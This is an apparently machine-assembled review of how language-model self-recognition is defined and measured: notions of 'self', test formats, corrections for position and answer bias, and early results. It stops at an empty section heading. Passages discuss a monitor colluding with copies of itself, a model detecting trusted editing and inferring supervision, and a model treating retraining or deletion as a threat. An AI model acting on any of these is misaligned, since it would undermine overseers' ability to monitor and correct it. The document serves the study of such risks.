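# Self-recognition in large language models: how it is defined and measured, and which notion of self matters for alignment and control

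## What "self" can mean for a language model

Self-recognition is a large language model's ability to tell its own text from text written by a person or another model. A large language model is a program that writes by predicting text, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers began studying this ability because developers now use models to grade and supervise the output of other models, and sometimes the same model is both grader and writer.

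Published answers to how often language models can recognise their own text range from hardly at all to nearly always. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, trace much of the disagreement to differences in operationalisation, meaning the choices that make the ability measurable, such as which texts a model sees, how the test lays them out and what it asks. They list the definition of "self" among these choices but do not test it. This choice hardly arises with a person, but "the model" can mean a file of numbers, a single conversation, a product line or a personality, and a text can belong to one of these without belonging to the others.

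### From weights to a conversation

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are adjusted during training. To generate text, a program splits the text so far (the context) into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the context and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same context produces more or less the same text each time. At higher temperatures, it picks at random, weighted by these probabilities, and two runs from the same context soon diverge.

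*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how a language model becomes an assistant. During pre-training, the model learns to continue books, news articles, code and forum threads. During post-training, the developer adjusts the model's weights on dialogues to make its replies helpful and accurate. Each dialogue consists of user turns, which hold what the person wrote, and assistant turns, which the model fills in. Many also open with a system message containing the developer's instructions. The model receives all of this as one text, with markers that show where each turn begins. An earlier assistant turn therefore counts as the model's own words only because a marker labels it that way, and anyone who controls the context can put words there that the model never wrote.

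One set of weights can serve many conversations at once. An instance is one running conversation or task, with its own context. It has no access to what another instance wrote unless a program copies that text into its context. An instance in this sense is not tied to one machine, since a service may send successive messages of one chat to different servers that hold identical weights. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts the philosopher David Chalmers's view that such an instance can still be real. He compares it to an online shopping cart, which also runs on many machines but which shoppers deal with as one persistent virtual object. Chalmers uses "thread" for the sequence of hardware instances that pass along the earlier conversation.

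### Six candidates

*The Pando Problem*, an essay on the individuality of AI systems, lists most of the things people might mean by the AI they are talking to: the conversation, the weights, the model family, the character, or AI systems as a whole. In experiments, it can also mean a specific checkpoint, because researchers often train a model further during a study.

The narrowest candidate for "self" is the instance. Its own texts are the assistant turns it generated in the current conversation, and its evidence for having written them is the context, which is easy to fake. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) places the same text in an assistant, user or system message and checks whether the model treats it differently. The model need not have generated the text that appears in its own role, so the test measures whether a model keeps track of whom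 the conversation names as the writer. To show that an instance can tell what it really wrote, a test would also have to include assistant turns that the instance didn't write, and the model would have to recognize them as not its own.

Most experiments take the self to be the weights, so any text those weights produced counts as the model's own, whichever conversation it came from. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), for example, the generator, which wrote the text, and the evaluator, which judges it or names its author, are the same model under different prompts. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of model cognition, calls the task amnesic because the evaluator cannot rely on memory and has to work from statistical regularities in the text. A model shows evidence of recognition if it sorts unlabelled texts correctly more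 often than chance after the researchers have ruled out easier cues such as length or quality.

A checkpoint is a saved state of a model's weights at one point in training. Further training changes the weights and so, strictly, makes a different model, but one can also count every state along one line of training as the same self. St. Amand and colleagues in effect do this. They fine-tune three models (train them further on a small set of examples) to identify their own text as theirs, then measure how highly each trained judge ranks the outputs of its base model, the state before fine-tuning. How much the two states have in common is an empirical question. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, some runs produced a model whose "summaries" contained only the characters 1 and 2. A test of this notion of self would mix texts from before and after the training and record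 which ones the trained model identifies as its own.

If "self" means a model family, such as Llama or Qwen, a model's own texts include those written by every member. A model that recognised its family would separate family texts from outsiders' texts but might still fail to tell its own from a sibling's. Family membership is not always clear. For example, Li and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model from Meta that DeepSeek trained further on text from its own model R1. This later training shaped the model's answers and leans it towards DeepSeek, so whoever designs a family-level test has to decide whether the original weights or the later training data determine its family.

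The character is the stable assistant personality that training gives a model, including what it says it is. Marks and colleagues hold that users mainly interact with this character, "the Assistant", and they distinguish it from the model that produces its lines, as one distinguishes a figure in a novel from the author. The same weights can produce different characters. In an example from *The Pando Problem*, a prompt introduces a talk between a wise fairy-tale squirrel and a young hero, and the model answers as the squirrel. The essay also predicts that a developer with enough transcripts could train another model to continue the old character with decent fidelity, so the same character may run on different weights. A model that recognised itself as the character would therefore identify as its own any text written in that character's voice, whichever weights produced it, but not the squirrel's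 text.

Evidence about character is hard to interpret, however, because a model can learn about a character from descriptions. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and co-workers, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. A model could likewise recognise its character's prose from having read about it, as any well-informed reader might. The name a model gives itself is even weaker evidence, because assistants from several developers other than OpenAI have claimed to be ChatGPT.

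In the broadest sense, the self is AI systems in general, and every machine-written text counts as the model's own. The evidence for this kind of self-recognition would be that a model can tell machine writing from human writing but can't make finer distinctions. This notion deserves more attention than it gets, because a test that compares a model's writing only with human writing can't distinguish it from the notion that the self is the model's weights. Panickssery and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. It may have recognised only that its summaries were machine-written.

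### One summary, several right answers

When a language model is asked "Did you write this?", the correct answer depends on how "self" is defined. For example, the question might be about a news summary in a user turn that was written yesterday by another instance of the same weights, or by a newer version of the model.

| Candidate self | Another instance of the same weights wrote it | A newer version wrote it |
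|---|---|---|
| This instance | No | No |
| These weights | Yes | No |
| One line of checkpoints | Yes | Yes, if the developer continued from the old weights; no, if training began afresh |
| Model family | Yes | Yes |
| Character | Yes, if yesterday's instance answered as the usual assistant | Yes, if the character survived the update |
| AI systems in general | Yes | Yes |

Today's instance has no record of yesterday's conversation. If "you" means the instance, "No, I did not write this" is an accurate reply about text from that conversation, but a test that defines the self by the weights will mark it as an error. This may affect real scores. In experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 was very reluctant to claim any single text as its own, including texts it had written. A narrow reading of "you" or a habit from post-training could explain this, and the scores alone are not enough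 to tell which.

The newer version might also produce exactly the same words. With a short summary at temperature zero this is quite possible. The right answer under the weights definition then switches from yes to no while the text in front of the evaluator stays identical, so no amount of skill could get both cases right. Authorship above the level of the instance is therefore a matter of probabilities over many texts. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the evaluator's own weights write summary $x$ of the article, and $Q(x)$ the probability that the newer version writes it. If the test draws the text from either source with equal chance, the best possible strategy is to name the source with the higher probability, and its accuracy is

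$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|.$$

When the two versions write alike, the sum is zero and no one can do better than chance. When they never produce the same summary, the sum is 2 and a perfect score is possible. A sum of 0.4, for example, would cap accuracy at 60%. A model may therefore score poorly against a closely related model because the two write alike, not because it lacks ability. St. Amand and colleagues mention this as one possible explanation for weak results between models, since current models share much of their training data, architecture and training objectives. The choice of "self" also sets the difficulty of the test, because it determines which texts must be told apart from the model's own.

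### The "prosaic" definition and claims about a self-concept

Panickssery and colleagues call their definition "prosaic" and contrast it with an "intentional" one. They use "self" only as an empirical label and do not claim that a model has any notion or representation of itself. In this sense, "self" describes a relation between two runs of a program, in which the model that judges a text is the same one that wrote it. This definition separates preferring one's own text from recognising it. A judge can rate its own summaries above others because they have features it rates highly, even if it cannot tell who wrote them, so experimenters can test whether preference and recognition are correlated.

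A system with no self-concept could satisfy this definition. For example, a separate classifier trained on summaries from GPT-4 and other sources might identify GPT-4's summaries very well, but that would not show that it thinks of itself as GPT-4. A high score on a prosaic test therefore shows that the model has usable information about its own style and can connect it to a question containing "you". Panickssery and colleagues elsewhere distinguish self-recognition from ordinary detection of AI text by its focus on "introspective capability", but their definition does not require introspection.

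*AwarenessBench* makes a stronger claim, treating self-recognition as a minimal form of self-awareness and referring to a minimal self-model of authorship. Its design does separate two abilities that a single yes-or-no question would combine, grouping texts by author and identifying which author is the model itself. The model first sees a pair of texts by two unnamed entities and has to say which entity is itself. It then has to attribute a new pair of texts. A model could group texts well without being able to identify itself as one of the authors. Only identifying itself bears on a self-concept, and a model could do that correctly by guessing from general knowledge of AI writing styles.

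Li and colleagues take a position between these two. They set aside subjective experience because no accepted test can establish it from outside, and define a "functional self" as the ability to distinguish what belongs to one's own role from what others supplied. They look for this ability in how the network's representation of a message differs when the message is given a different role label. Their definition therefore involves a claim about internal representations, which the prosaic definition avoids, and it concerns the model's role in the conversation. This ability would not help today's instance recognize a summary that yesterday's instance wrote, because the summary arrives in a user turn with no mark of its origin.

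### Where to draw the boundary

A person's body, memories, motives and name nearly always go together, so there is no need to specify which of them "self" refers to. *The Pando Problem* argues that researchers carry this assumption over to AI when they speak of a model that schemes or protects its goals. The essay is named after a grove of quaking aspen in Utah, which has about 47,000 genetically identical trunks on one root system. Each trunk can be counted as an individual because a forester can cut it down and leave the rest standing, but the whole grove can also be counted as one individual because the trunks share their roots and genome. The correct count depends on the purpose of counting, and the essay holds that AI systems are more like plants than people in this respect.

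Thinking of a model's self in human terms can lead to two opposite mistakes, according to the essay. A researcher may overestimate how coherent and stable a model's aims are, although they shift with the context, or underestimate how easily separate instances cooperate. Some safety schemes set AI systems against each other like players in a game. The essay compares this to a sword fight with toothpicks between one's own two hands, where each hand "knows" too much about the other for a real contest. Two copies of the same weights may be closer to two hands than to two players. The essay offers these analogies as aids to intuition, without measurements. They do not establish that copies cooperate, but they do show that an argument about collusion must first specify what counts as a player.

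Where a model draws the boundary of itself may also affect its behavior. If it identifies with its weights, a developer's plan to retrain or delete them looks like a threat. A model that identifies with its character could be indifferent to its weights but care that its transcripts end up in its successor's training data. One that identifies with the whole model family might regard replacement as a normal stage of its existence.

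The post *Models differ in identity propensities* reports two experiments on whether models favour one boundary of the self. The researchers described a model's identity in its system prompt, told it that this identity might be replaced, and asked it to rate a switch to each description on a list. The labels were neutral, the order was random, and the model had to give its reasons before its ratings. The first experiment used seven descriptions and fifteen models from six developers, ranging from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. On a scale from −2 to +2, the average rating was 0.59 for a self located in the weights, 0.58 for a self located in the character and 0.58 for a paraphrase of the weights text. A purely professional role averaged near zero. Membership in a research programme (−0.81) and a bare list of behavioural rules (−0.96) scored lower, and a version of the weights text with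 planted contradictions scored lowest, at −1.72. The near-identical scores for the weights text and its paraphrase suggest that the models responded to meaning rather than phrasing.

The second experiment compared six coherent identities on thirteen of these or closely related models: the instance, the weights, all running instances together, the family across versions, the character, and the model along with its tools and memory. When the prompt said only that the model was an AI assistant, eleven of the thirteen rated the character highest. When the prompt gave a model one of the six identities, the model tended to keep it. Averaged over models, the identity in the prompt received between 4.49 and 4.96 out of 5 and came first in 75 to 96% of trials. GPT-5.2 was one exception, since it never put the identity of all running instances first, even when the prompt gave it that identity. Depending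 on the model, the appeal of the identity being rated explained 22 to 55% of the variation in ratings, and the effects of the identity in the prompt explained 15 to 55%.

The preference for character is real in these data, but a paragraph in the prompt can override it. The preference may also simply reflect post-training, since developers train models in how to talk about themselves. Discussing a parallel question about how agent-like models consider themselves to be, the post cautions that conventions from post-training have the most influence on single-turn choices.

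A model can prefer the identity in its system prompt even when that identity contradicts itself. Another researcher tested this by writing a self-contradictory version of each of the six identities and repeating the procedure on Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3. Every coherent identity still had a higher average rating than its contradictory counterpart. But when a contradictory identity was in the system prompt, it received the highest average rating in 36 of 48 set-ups and the second highest in the other twelve. Much of this result comes from GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, which preferred the identity they held in every set-up. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions and sometimes endorsed the identity anyway, for instance by calling the tensions productive. The follow-up was a quick study without error bars, so the exact counts deserve little weight. It still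 weakens the case for treating stability as a sign that an identity fits, because the ratings partly measure a preference for whichever identity is in the system prompt.

None of these ratings measures self-recognition. A model may consistently prefer to describe itself as a character and still be unable to identify that character's prose among other texts. Asking the model which self a test should use cannot settle the question.

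### Who depends on which self

A judge is a model that scores or ranks answers, often to compare models or produce training data. If it gives answers from its own weights, or from a closely related model such as an earlier checkpoint, better marks than they deserve, the result is distorted. The relevant "self" here is the weights and close relatives of the model, not the instance, because the judge normally reads the answers in a fresh context.

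A monitor checks actions for harm or error, and developers sometimes let a model monitor itself. In that case, the central notion of self is the instance, together with the labels that mark actions as its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) defines the bias in its title as a tendency to rate an action more positively when the prompt presents it as the model's own. The label may be false, so the bias could appear even if the model doesn't recognise its own style. The study separates on-policy cases, where the model generated the action, from off-policy cases, where the action came from another source. If the leniency appears only on-policy, a test with prepared off-policy examples will make the monitor look better than it is. For the separate risk of collusion, the relevant self is the weights, because a monitor that recognises the work of another copy of itself might let it pass even though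 the two share no conversation.

Developers who train a stable character use another notion of self, in which the assistant stays the same when the prompt changes and often when the weights change too. A new version that labels its predecessor's summaries as another model's would fail a self-recognition test at the level of checkpoints, but it might still have the character its developer intended to keep.

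## How a self-recognition test is built and scored

Most self-recognition tests have the same five steps. Researchers choose writing tasks, collect texts on them from several models, show the texts to an evaluator, ask it who wrote them, and score its answers against the true authorship. St. Amand and colleagues varied four choices within these steps: the kind of writing, the question, the number of texts the evaluator sees at once, and the part of the conversation that contains them. Their test is the main example here because it covers more formats than the five earlier studies they compare it with.

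### Collecting the texts

The kind of writing, or task domain, affects how much of an author's style can show. A news summary of at most 30 words, which Panickssery and colleagues requested for one of their two datasets, leaves much less room for style than an open-ended reply. St. Amand and colleagues took 250 prompts from four public datasets: 50 how-to articles to summarise, 100 requests from real conversations with assistants, 50 questions on sensitive topics and 50 programming problems. They had 21 models answer every prompt at temperature 1. The sensitive questions, such as how to fake a bank statement for a loan, can separate models by whether they comply at all. One model, GPT-OSS 120B, refused most of them, and a refusal reflects the developer's policy as much as the model's way of writing.

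Researchers then remove obvious giveaways. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, deleted answers that named a model or its developer. Panickssery and colleagues stripped bullet points and opening phrases such as "Here are some highlights", and matched the punctuation to that of human summaries. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, a study of computer code, excluded pairs in which both models had written the same program, since no evaluator could tell those apart. But a habit of opening with "Here are some highlights" is part of a model's style, and a judge in ordinary use would see it, so a test on cleaned text measures recognition only from the clues that remain.

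The evaluator usually sees the original task as well as the text, so it can compare the text with what it would have written. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) showed only the text, which makes its test harder to compare with the others, even where the question is almost the same.

### Asking the question

St. Amand and colleagues used six combinations of question and layout, and in each the evaluator had to reply with a single digit. The table paraphrases the prompt for each combination and gives the closest real situation.

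| Format | What the evaluator sees and has to decide | Closest real situation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, pair, user turn | One message with a request and two responses, one by the evaluator in another conversation and one by a different model. Which is its own? | A judge compares two outside answers |
| Recognition, single text, user turn | One message with a request and one response, picked at random from a pool that is half the evaluator's work. Is it its own? | A monitor reviews one piece of outside work |
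| Recognition, pair, assistant turns | The same request twice, with a different reply each time. A final message explains that another model's text has replaced one reply. Which is the original? | A model looks back at two of its replies after someone has swapped one |
| Recognition, single text, assistant turn | One request and one reply. A final message gives a 50% chance that another model's text has replaced the reply. Is it the original? | A model continues after someone may have edited its last reply |
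| Preference, pair, user turn | A request and two responses. Which has the higher quality? | A judge ranks answers |
| Preference, single text, user turn | A request and one response. Does it meet the evaluator's own standards of quality? | A judge passes or fails one answer |

The preference questions serve as a comparison, with nearly the same wording as the recognition questions but asking about quality instead of authorship. If an evaluator picks the same texts for both, its recognition score may reflect little more than its preferences. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) combines the two questions differently, by having judges grade each output and also predict whether they wrote it. The researchers can then check whether a judge grades outputs it identifies as its own more generously than outputs it wrote but failed to identify.

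The pairwise format is easier because the evaluator can compare the texts directly and can rely on exactly one being its own, so it only has to pick the more likely one. With a single text, it also has to decide how much evidence justifies a "yes", which depends on how common its own texts are. St. Amand and colleagues tell the evaluator that half of the pool is its work. Bai and colleagues give no proportion, so an evaluator that assumed most text in the world came from someone else could reasonably answer "no" even to a text that looked somewhat like its own.

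Moving a text from the user turn to an assistant turn changes only the markers around it, but this changes the meaning of the question. In the user-turn format, the evaluator's own text comes from another conversation, so "you" has to mean the weights. In the assistant-turn format, the final message is about replies in the current conversation, which suggests that "you" means the instance. Yet the current instance wrote neither reply. The researchers pasted both from a stored collection, and the "original" is a text that the same weights once produced for the same request. The instance cannot correctly answer that it wrote neither, because no digit stands for that answer. The pair in assistant turns is also artificial because a model that really received the same request twice would write its second reply with the first in view, whereas these texts come from separate runs.

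The distinction between the two layouts still matters because they correspond to different risks. Text in a user turn resembles what a judge or monitor reads, while text in an assistant turn resembles what a model sees when someone has altered the record of its earlier output. Some AI control schemes, which aim to use a model safely even if it might be working against its developers, make such alterations. In trusted editing, for example, a weaker but more trustworthy model rewrites parts of a stronger model's output. If the stronger model noticed the change, it might infer that someone was supervising it. All five earlier studies that St. Amand and colleagues reviewed put the texts in user turns, so their results provide little evidence about this risk.

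*Self-Attribution Bias* uses turn placement for a different purpose. It compares a model's ratings of an output under three conditions: no author is stated, a label in the same turn names the model as the author, or an earlier turn has established that the model is the author.

### Choices not yet tested

Besides the definition of "self", St. Amand and colleagues list three choices that they did not vary, one of which is the pool of other texts. Davidson and colleagues and Bai and colleagues drew theirs from other models, while Panickssery and colleagues also included human summaries. Like the definition of "self", this choice affects how hard the test is. The pool could also include hybrids, such as a text that one model drafted and another revised. A yes-or-no question about a hybrid may not have a right answer, and researchers would have to decide how much revision makes a text the reviser's.

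The earlier studies showed evaluators only final answers, so the effect of also showing reasoning traces is untested. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps may show habits that the polished answer hides. This matters for control because a model that can reliably recognize its own reasoning could detect a step that someone has inserted. St. Amand and colleagues ran three models with and without reasoning before the verdict, but this comparison concerns the evaluator's own reasoning rather than the text it is given to judge.

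Finally, researchers can read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, instead of asking it a question. To do this, they train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from the activations. A model might carry information about authorship in its activations without using it in its answer, so a probe could succeed even though the model fails a prompted test. A successful probe shows only that researchers can extract the information. To show that the model uses it, they have to change the activations and see how the answers change. St. Amand and colleagues cite work of this kind by Ackerman and Panickssery, who found a direction in the activations of Llama 3 8B that steers what the model believes about authorship. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a possible mechanism, in which a model checks its activations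 to see whether the text in its turn fits what it had intended to write. Developers of commercial models keep the weights private, so outside researchers generally can't run such experiments on them. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues designed their test to need only a model's written output.

### Correcting for position

Language models often favour an option because of where it appears. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries in a pair, GPT-4 chose the same position, and therefore the other summary, in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. These figures are averaged over recognition and preference questions.

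The usual remedy is to present every pair in both orders. An evaluator that always picks the first text is then right once and wrong once per pair, so it scores 50% and its position bias isn't mistaken for recognition. Swapping can also hide a weak ability to recognize its own text, because a strong position bias outweighs that ability in both orders. Panickssery and colleagues reduced this problem by using the probabilities that the evaluator assigned to the two answers, not just its final choice. Suppose an evaluator gives the first text a probability of 0.95 when that text is its own, and 0.70 when it isn't. It picks the first text both times, so its choices score 50%. But its average probability for its own text is (0.95 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.625, so it leans towards the right answer.

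Another option is to discard every pair on which the evaluator reverses its answer. Panickssery and colleagues tried this as a check, but it works only when enough pairs remain. On one of the two news datasets, Llama 2 reversed its answer on nearly every recognition pair, which left too few to score.

Position bias has to be corrected within each version of the test, because estimating a model's bias once and subtracting it is not reliable. Davidson and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus preferred the last option and Llama 3 8B the first, while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no bias between two options but strongly favoured the later ones among three or five. Longer answers strengthened any bias these three models had.

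When an evaluator judges one text at a time, there is no order to swap, but it may still prefer one digit to the other. St. Amand and colleagues therefore present each text twice, with "1" meaning "mine" the first time and "2" meaning "mine" the second, and count both answers. This separates a preference for a digit from a tendency to claim texts as its own.

### Correcting for uniform answers

That tendency needs a separate correction. Some evaluators claim to have written nearly every text they see, and others almost none. In the experiments of Barkhordar and Thapa, GPT-5 did not answer "yes" to any of 1,668 programs, although it had written a third of them. Its raw accuracy was still above 60%, because most of the programs were not its own.

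The corrected score gives equal weight to the two kinds of text, however many of each the test contains:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{accuracy on own text}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{accuracy on other text}).$$

St. Amand and colleagues score single texts this way, and Barkhordar and Thapa use the same formula under its common statistical name, balanced accuracy. Let $c_{\text{own}}$ be the share of its own texts that an evaluator claims and $c_{\text{other}}$ the share of other texts that it claims. Its accuracy on other text is then $1 - c_{\text{other}}$, and the formula becomes

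$$S = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(c_{\text{own}} - c_{\text{other}}).$$

S depends only on the gap between how often an evaluator claims its own texts and how often it claims other texts. An evaluator that claims 90% of its own texts and 80% of the others is right about 90% of its own and 20% of the others, which average to S = 0.55. Its 90% mostly reflects a readiness to claim any text. In a test where one text in ten is its own, an evaluator that always answers "not mine" has a raw accuracy of 90%. But it is right about none of its own texts and all of the others, so S = 0.50, the same as guessing.

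The table adds two more hypothetical evaluators and shows how raw accuracy changes with the mix of texts while S stays the same.

| Evaluator | Raw accuracy, half the texts its own | Raw accuracy, one in ten its own | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims 90% of its own, 80% of others | 55% | 27% | 0.55 |
| Always "not mine" | 50% | 90% | 0.50 |
| Always "mine" | 50% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Claims 20% of its own, 5% of others | 57.5% | 87.5% | 0.575 |

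Bai and colleagues tested ten models on pools in which each had written a tenth of the texts, and compared raw accuracy with the 90% that a model would score by always answering "no". To exceed 90% in such a pool, an evaluator has to identify its own texts as its own at more than nine times the rate at which it misidentifies other texts as its own. The evaluator in the last row has the highest S in the table but still scores below 90%. Falling below 90% is therefore weak evidence that a model can't recognize its own texts.

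Bai and colleagues also report how often each model answered "yes", along with its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of claimed texts that are the model's own) with recall (the share of its own texts that it claims). Always answering "no" gives a poor F1, but always answering "yes" gives a precision of 10% and a recall of 100% in this pool, for an F1 of about 18%. Claiming one text in ten at random gives an F1 of only 10%. An F1 above 10% can therefore come from over-claiming alone, as Bai and colleagues point out for several of their models.

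For single texts, Panickssery and colleagues use another scale, which divides the evaluator's confidence that it wrote its own text by the sum of that confidence and its confidence that it wrote a rival text on the same article. An evaluator with a confidence of 2% for its own texts and 1% for others scores 0.67, while one with 90% and 80% scores 0.53. If these percentages were instead the rates at which the evaluators claimed texts as their own, S would rank the two evaluators in the opposite order, at 0.505 and 0.55. The ratio picks up a faint signal in a model that rarely claims a text, whereas S measures how useful the model's answers would be to someone who acted on them. Because the two scores measure different quantities, they shouldn't be compared directly.

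S can't detect self-recognition ability in a model that always gives the same answer, even if the probabilities behind that answer differ between its own texts and others. S also shrinks the differences between rivals, because an evaluator's accuracy on its own texts stays the same whichever rival wrote the other texts, and so only half of the score can change with the rival. St. Amand and colleagues allow for this when they compare single texts with pairs.

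A test also needs a rule for scoring refusals. Bai and colleagues counted any reply that contained "yes" as a yes, so "I can't answer yes or no" would count as a claim. Barkhordar and Thapa accepted a reply only if its first line contained only the answer, and they left refusals out of the two claim rates. This choice matters because GPT-5 declined to answer for 5 to 10% of the single programs, usually on the grounds that it couldn't know whether it had written them.

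A high score may still come from a simple cue after these corrections. Barkhordar and Thapa therefore run seven mechanical rules on the same pairs, such as "choose the longer program" or "choose the one with a built-in description". If a rule scores as well as the evaluator, the evaluator's score can be explained without assuming that it knows its own style. They also train a classifier on the programs to measure how much information about authorship the code contains. Without this check, a low score could mean either that the evaluator missed the clues or that there were hardly any.

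### Naming the author

Some tests ask which model wrote a text. Bai and colleagues have the evaluator choose from a list of ten model names, including its own, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. Unlike a yes-or-no question, this format shows which models the evaluator names when it is wrong. That makes it easy to see, for instance, when an evaluator credits most texts to one famous model.

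It also requires the evaluator to identify itself by the right name, which new models often can't do. GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that "gpt-5" was not a real model, because its training data came from before its release. Bai and colleagues checked by asking each of the ten models who it was, ten times. Nine always named the right family, but GLM-4.5 called itself Claude half the time. Such a model could recognise its own style and still pick the wrong name.

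Barkhordar and Thapa use a smaller version of the task. A judge sees two programs and the names of their two authors, and has to say which program a given author wrote. An early version of their prompt listed the names in the same order as the programs, and most judges scored between 86 and 99% from that order alone. The researchers then randomised the two orders separately.

For some pairs, they also asked the same judge about each author. A judge that can tell the styles apart should pick a different program for each author, while one that guesses will do so on only half of the pairs. This check reveals when a judge reliably separates the two styles but swaps the authors' names. Such a judge scores far below chance, and averaging its accuracy with other results would hide the evidence that it can tell the texts apart.

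### Questions a model writes for itself

Davidson and colleagues base their test on security questions, such as a bank asking a customer for the name of their first teacher, but let the models write the questions. In the first stage, each model writes questions whose answers should help it tell another instance of itself from a different model. The questions must not reveal their purpose. In the second stage, all ten models answer the questions without any explanation, and the model that wrote a question has no record of doing so. In the third stage, each model is shown a question with two, three or five answers and has to pick its own.

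Each model generated 500 questions, and the researchers sampled 300 of them. After removing answers that named a model or developer, they had between 50 and 200 questions left per author. Many of these call for an arbitrary choice, such as inventing a being and giving it three unusual powers. Such questions have no correct answer, but a model with information about its own habits could predict its likely answer. Others ask for a poem, a memory of a stadium concert, or the number of times the letter "e" appears in a sentence. The counting question is a poor choice because every model that counts correctly gives the same answer. The researchers repeated the test with answers limited to 100 and 250 words to check whether answer length caused the results.

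This method lets a model with some self-knowledge use it in advance, by choosing topics on which it is distinctive. But it also makes failure harder to interpret, because a model might recognise its own writing but be bad at inventing questions that bring out the differences. Davidson and colleagues therefore also had each model judge answers to questions that the other models had written, and found that models did no better on their own questions.

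Scores with two, three and five options are not directly comparable, because guessing is right 50%, 33% and 20% of the time. Davidson and colleagues convert them with a simple model of the choice. The evaluator gives each answer a score with some random noise and picks the highest. Scores for other models' answers have an average of 0, scores for its own answer have an average of X, and all have a standard deviation of 1. X then stands for the ability to recognise oneself. With n options, the chance of picking the right answer is

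$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(z - X)\,\Phi(z)^{\,n-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi(z - X)$ is the probability density that the evaluator's own answer scores $z$, and $\Phi(z)^{n-1}$ is the probability that all the other answers score lower. For X = 0, this is chance. For X = 1, it gives about 76% with two options, 63% with three and 49% with five, so a drop from 76 to 49% need not mean that the evaluator got worse.

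The conversion assumes that an answer's score doesn't depend on which other answers appear with it. The converted results were close together for most of the ten models. They diverged for Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and GPT-4, possibly because longer prompts with more options changed the position bias.

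## What the tests found and why studies disagreed

### Early results on news summaries

GPT-4 identified its own news summaries with 73.5% accuracy in a test by Panickssery and colleagues. It saw an article with two summaries, one its own and the other by GPT-3.5, Llama 2 or a human, and had to pick its own. The summaries covered 2,000 articles from two datasets, one with single-sentence summaries and the other with summaries of three or four short highlights. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 took the same test.

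The study's main measure is the average probability that an evaluator gave to its own summary. GPT-4 scored 0.67 on the single sentences and 0.75 on the highlights. GPT-3.5 scored 0.54 and 0.48, and Llama 2 scored about 0.51 on both. Averaged over the two datasets, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each scored only 0.51, which is hardly different from guessing, although the paper reports that all three models scored above 50%.

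Scores also depended on who wrote the other summary. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones, and GPT-3.5 had trouble telling its own from GPT-4's. GPT-4 was no better at telling its summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's. The researchers had expected it to be, because Llama 2 is the weaker model and its writing should be less similar to GPT-4's.

When models judged one summary at a time, scores fell for every model, and only GPT-4 still separated its own summaries from others to a meaningful degree. On the ratio scale that Panickssery and colleagues use for single texts, where 0.5 means no separation, GPT-4 scored about 0.71 against human summaries and between 0.53 and 0.64 against those of other models. Its yes-or-no answers alone would not have shown this separation. They would have been almost all "no", because its average confidence that it had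 written a text stayed below 0.2 for every source, including its own summaries. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 averaged above 0.7 for every source.

Training quickly improved self-recognition in one of the models. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs from 500 articles, with the right answers supplied, and report that both then exceeded 90% accuracy. Their detailed results support this for GPT-3.5. It scored 0.90 for single sentences and 0.96 for highlights on new articles from the dataset it had trained on. It scored 0.74 and 0.76 on the dataset it had not trained on, so a good part of the skill carried over.

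The result "over 90% after fine-tuning" applies to GPT-3.5 but not to Llama 2, whose best score on either dataset was 0.79. After training on 500 examples, Llama 2 scored 0.45 on single sentences and 0.59 on highlights when tested on the dataset it had trained on. Discarding the pairs on which it reversed its answer raises the first figure to 89% but lowers the second to 47%. One control run also suggests that Llama 2's scores are unreliable. A version trained to answer "1" every time has a recognition score of 0.95 on highlights, although it picked the other summary in 98% of pairs when the order changed. A misprint or a quirk of the scoring could explain this.

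Even the ranking of the models may depend on the kind of text. Panickssery and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Hoelscher-Obermaier and co-workers that used pairs of ten-sentence fables. GPT-3.5 did better on that test than GPT-4, which scored below 50%.

The second early result in favour of self-recognition comes from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine, Chughtai and colleagues published in 2024 to test what models know about themselves and their circumstances. According to St. Amand and colleagues, in its recognition test a model chooses between a text it wrote and one a person wrote, and several models beat chance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes the results as mixed across models but clearly above chance for some. Because the other text was always human-written, a model could pass by picking out the machine-written one, without knowing anything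 specific about its own style.

### Ten models against a 90% threshold

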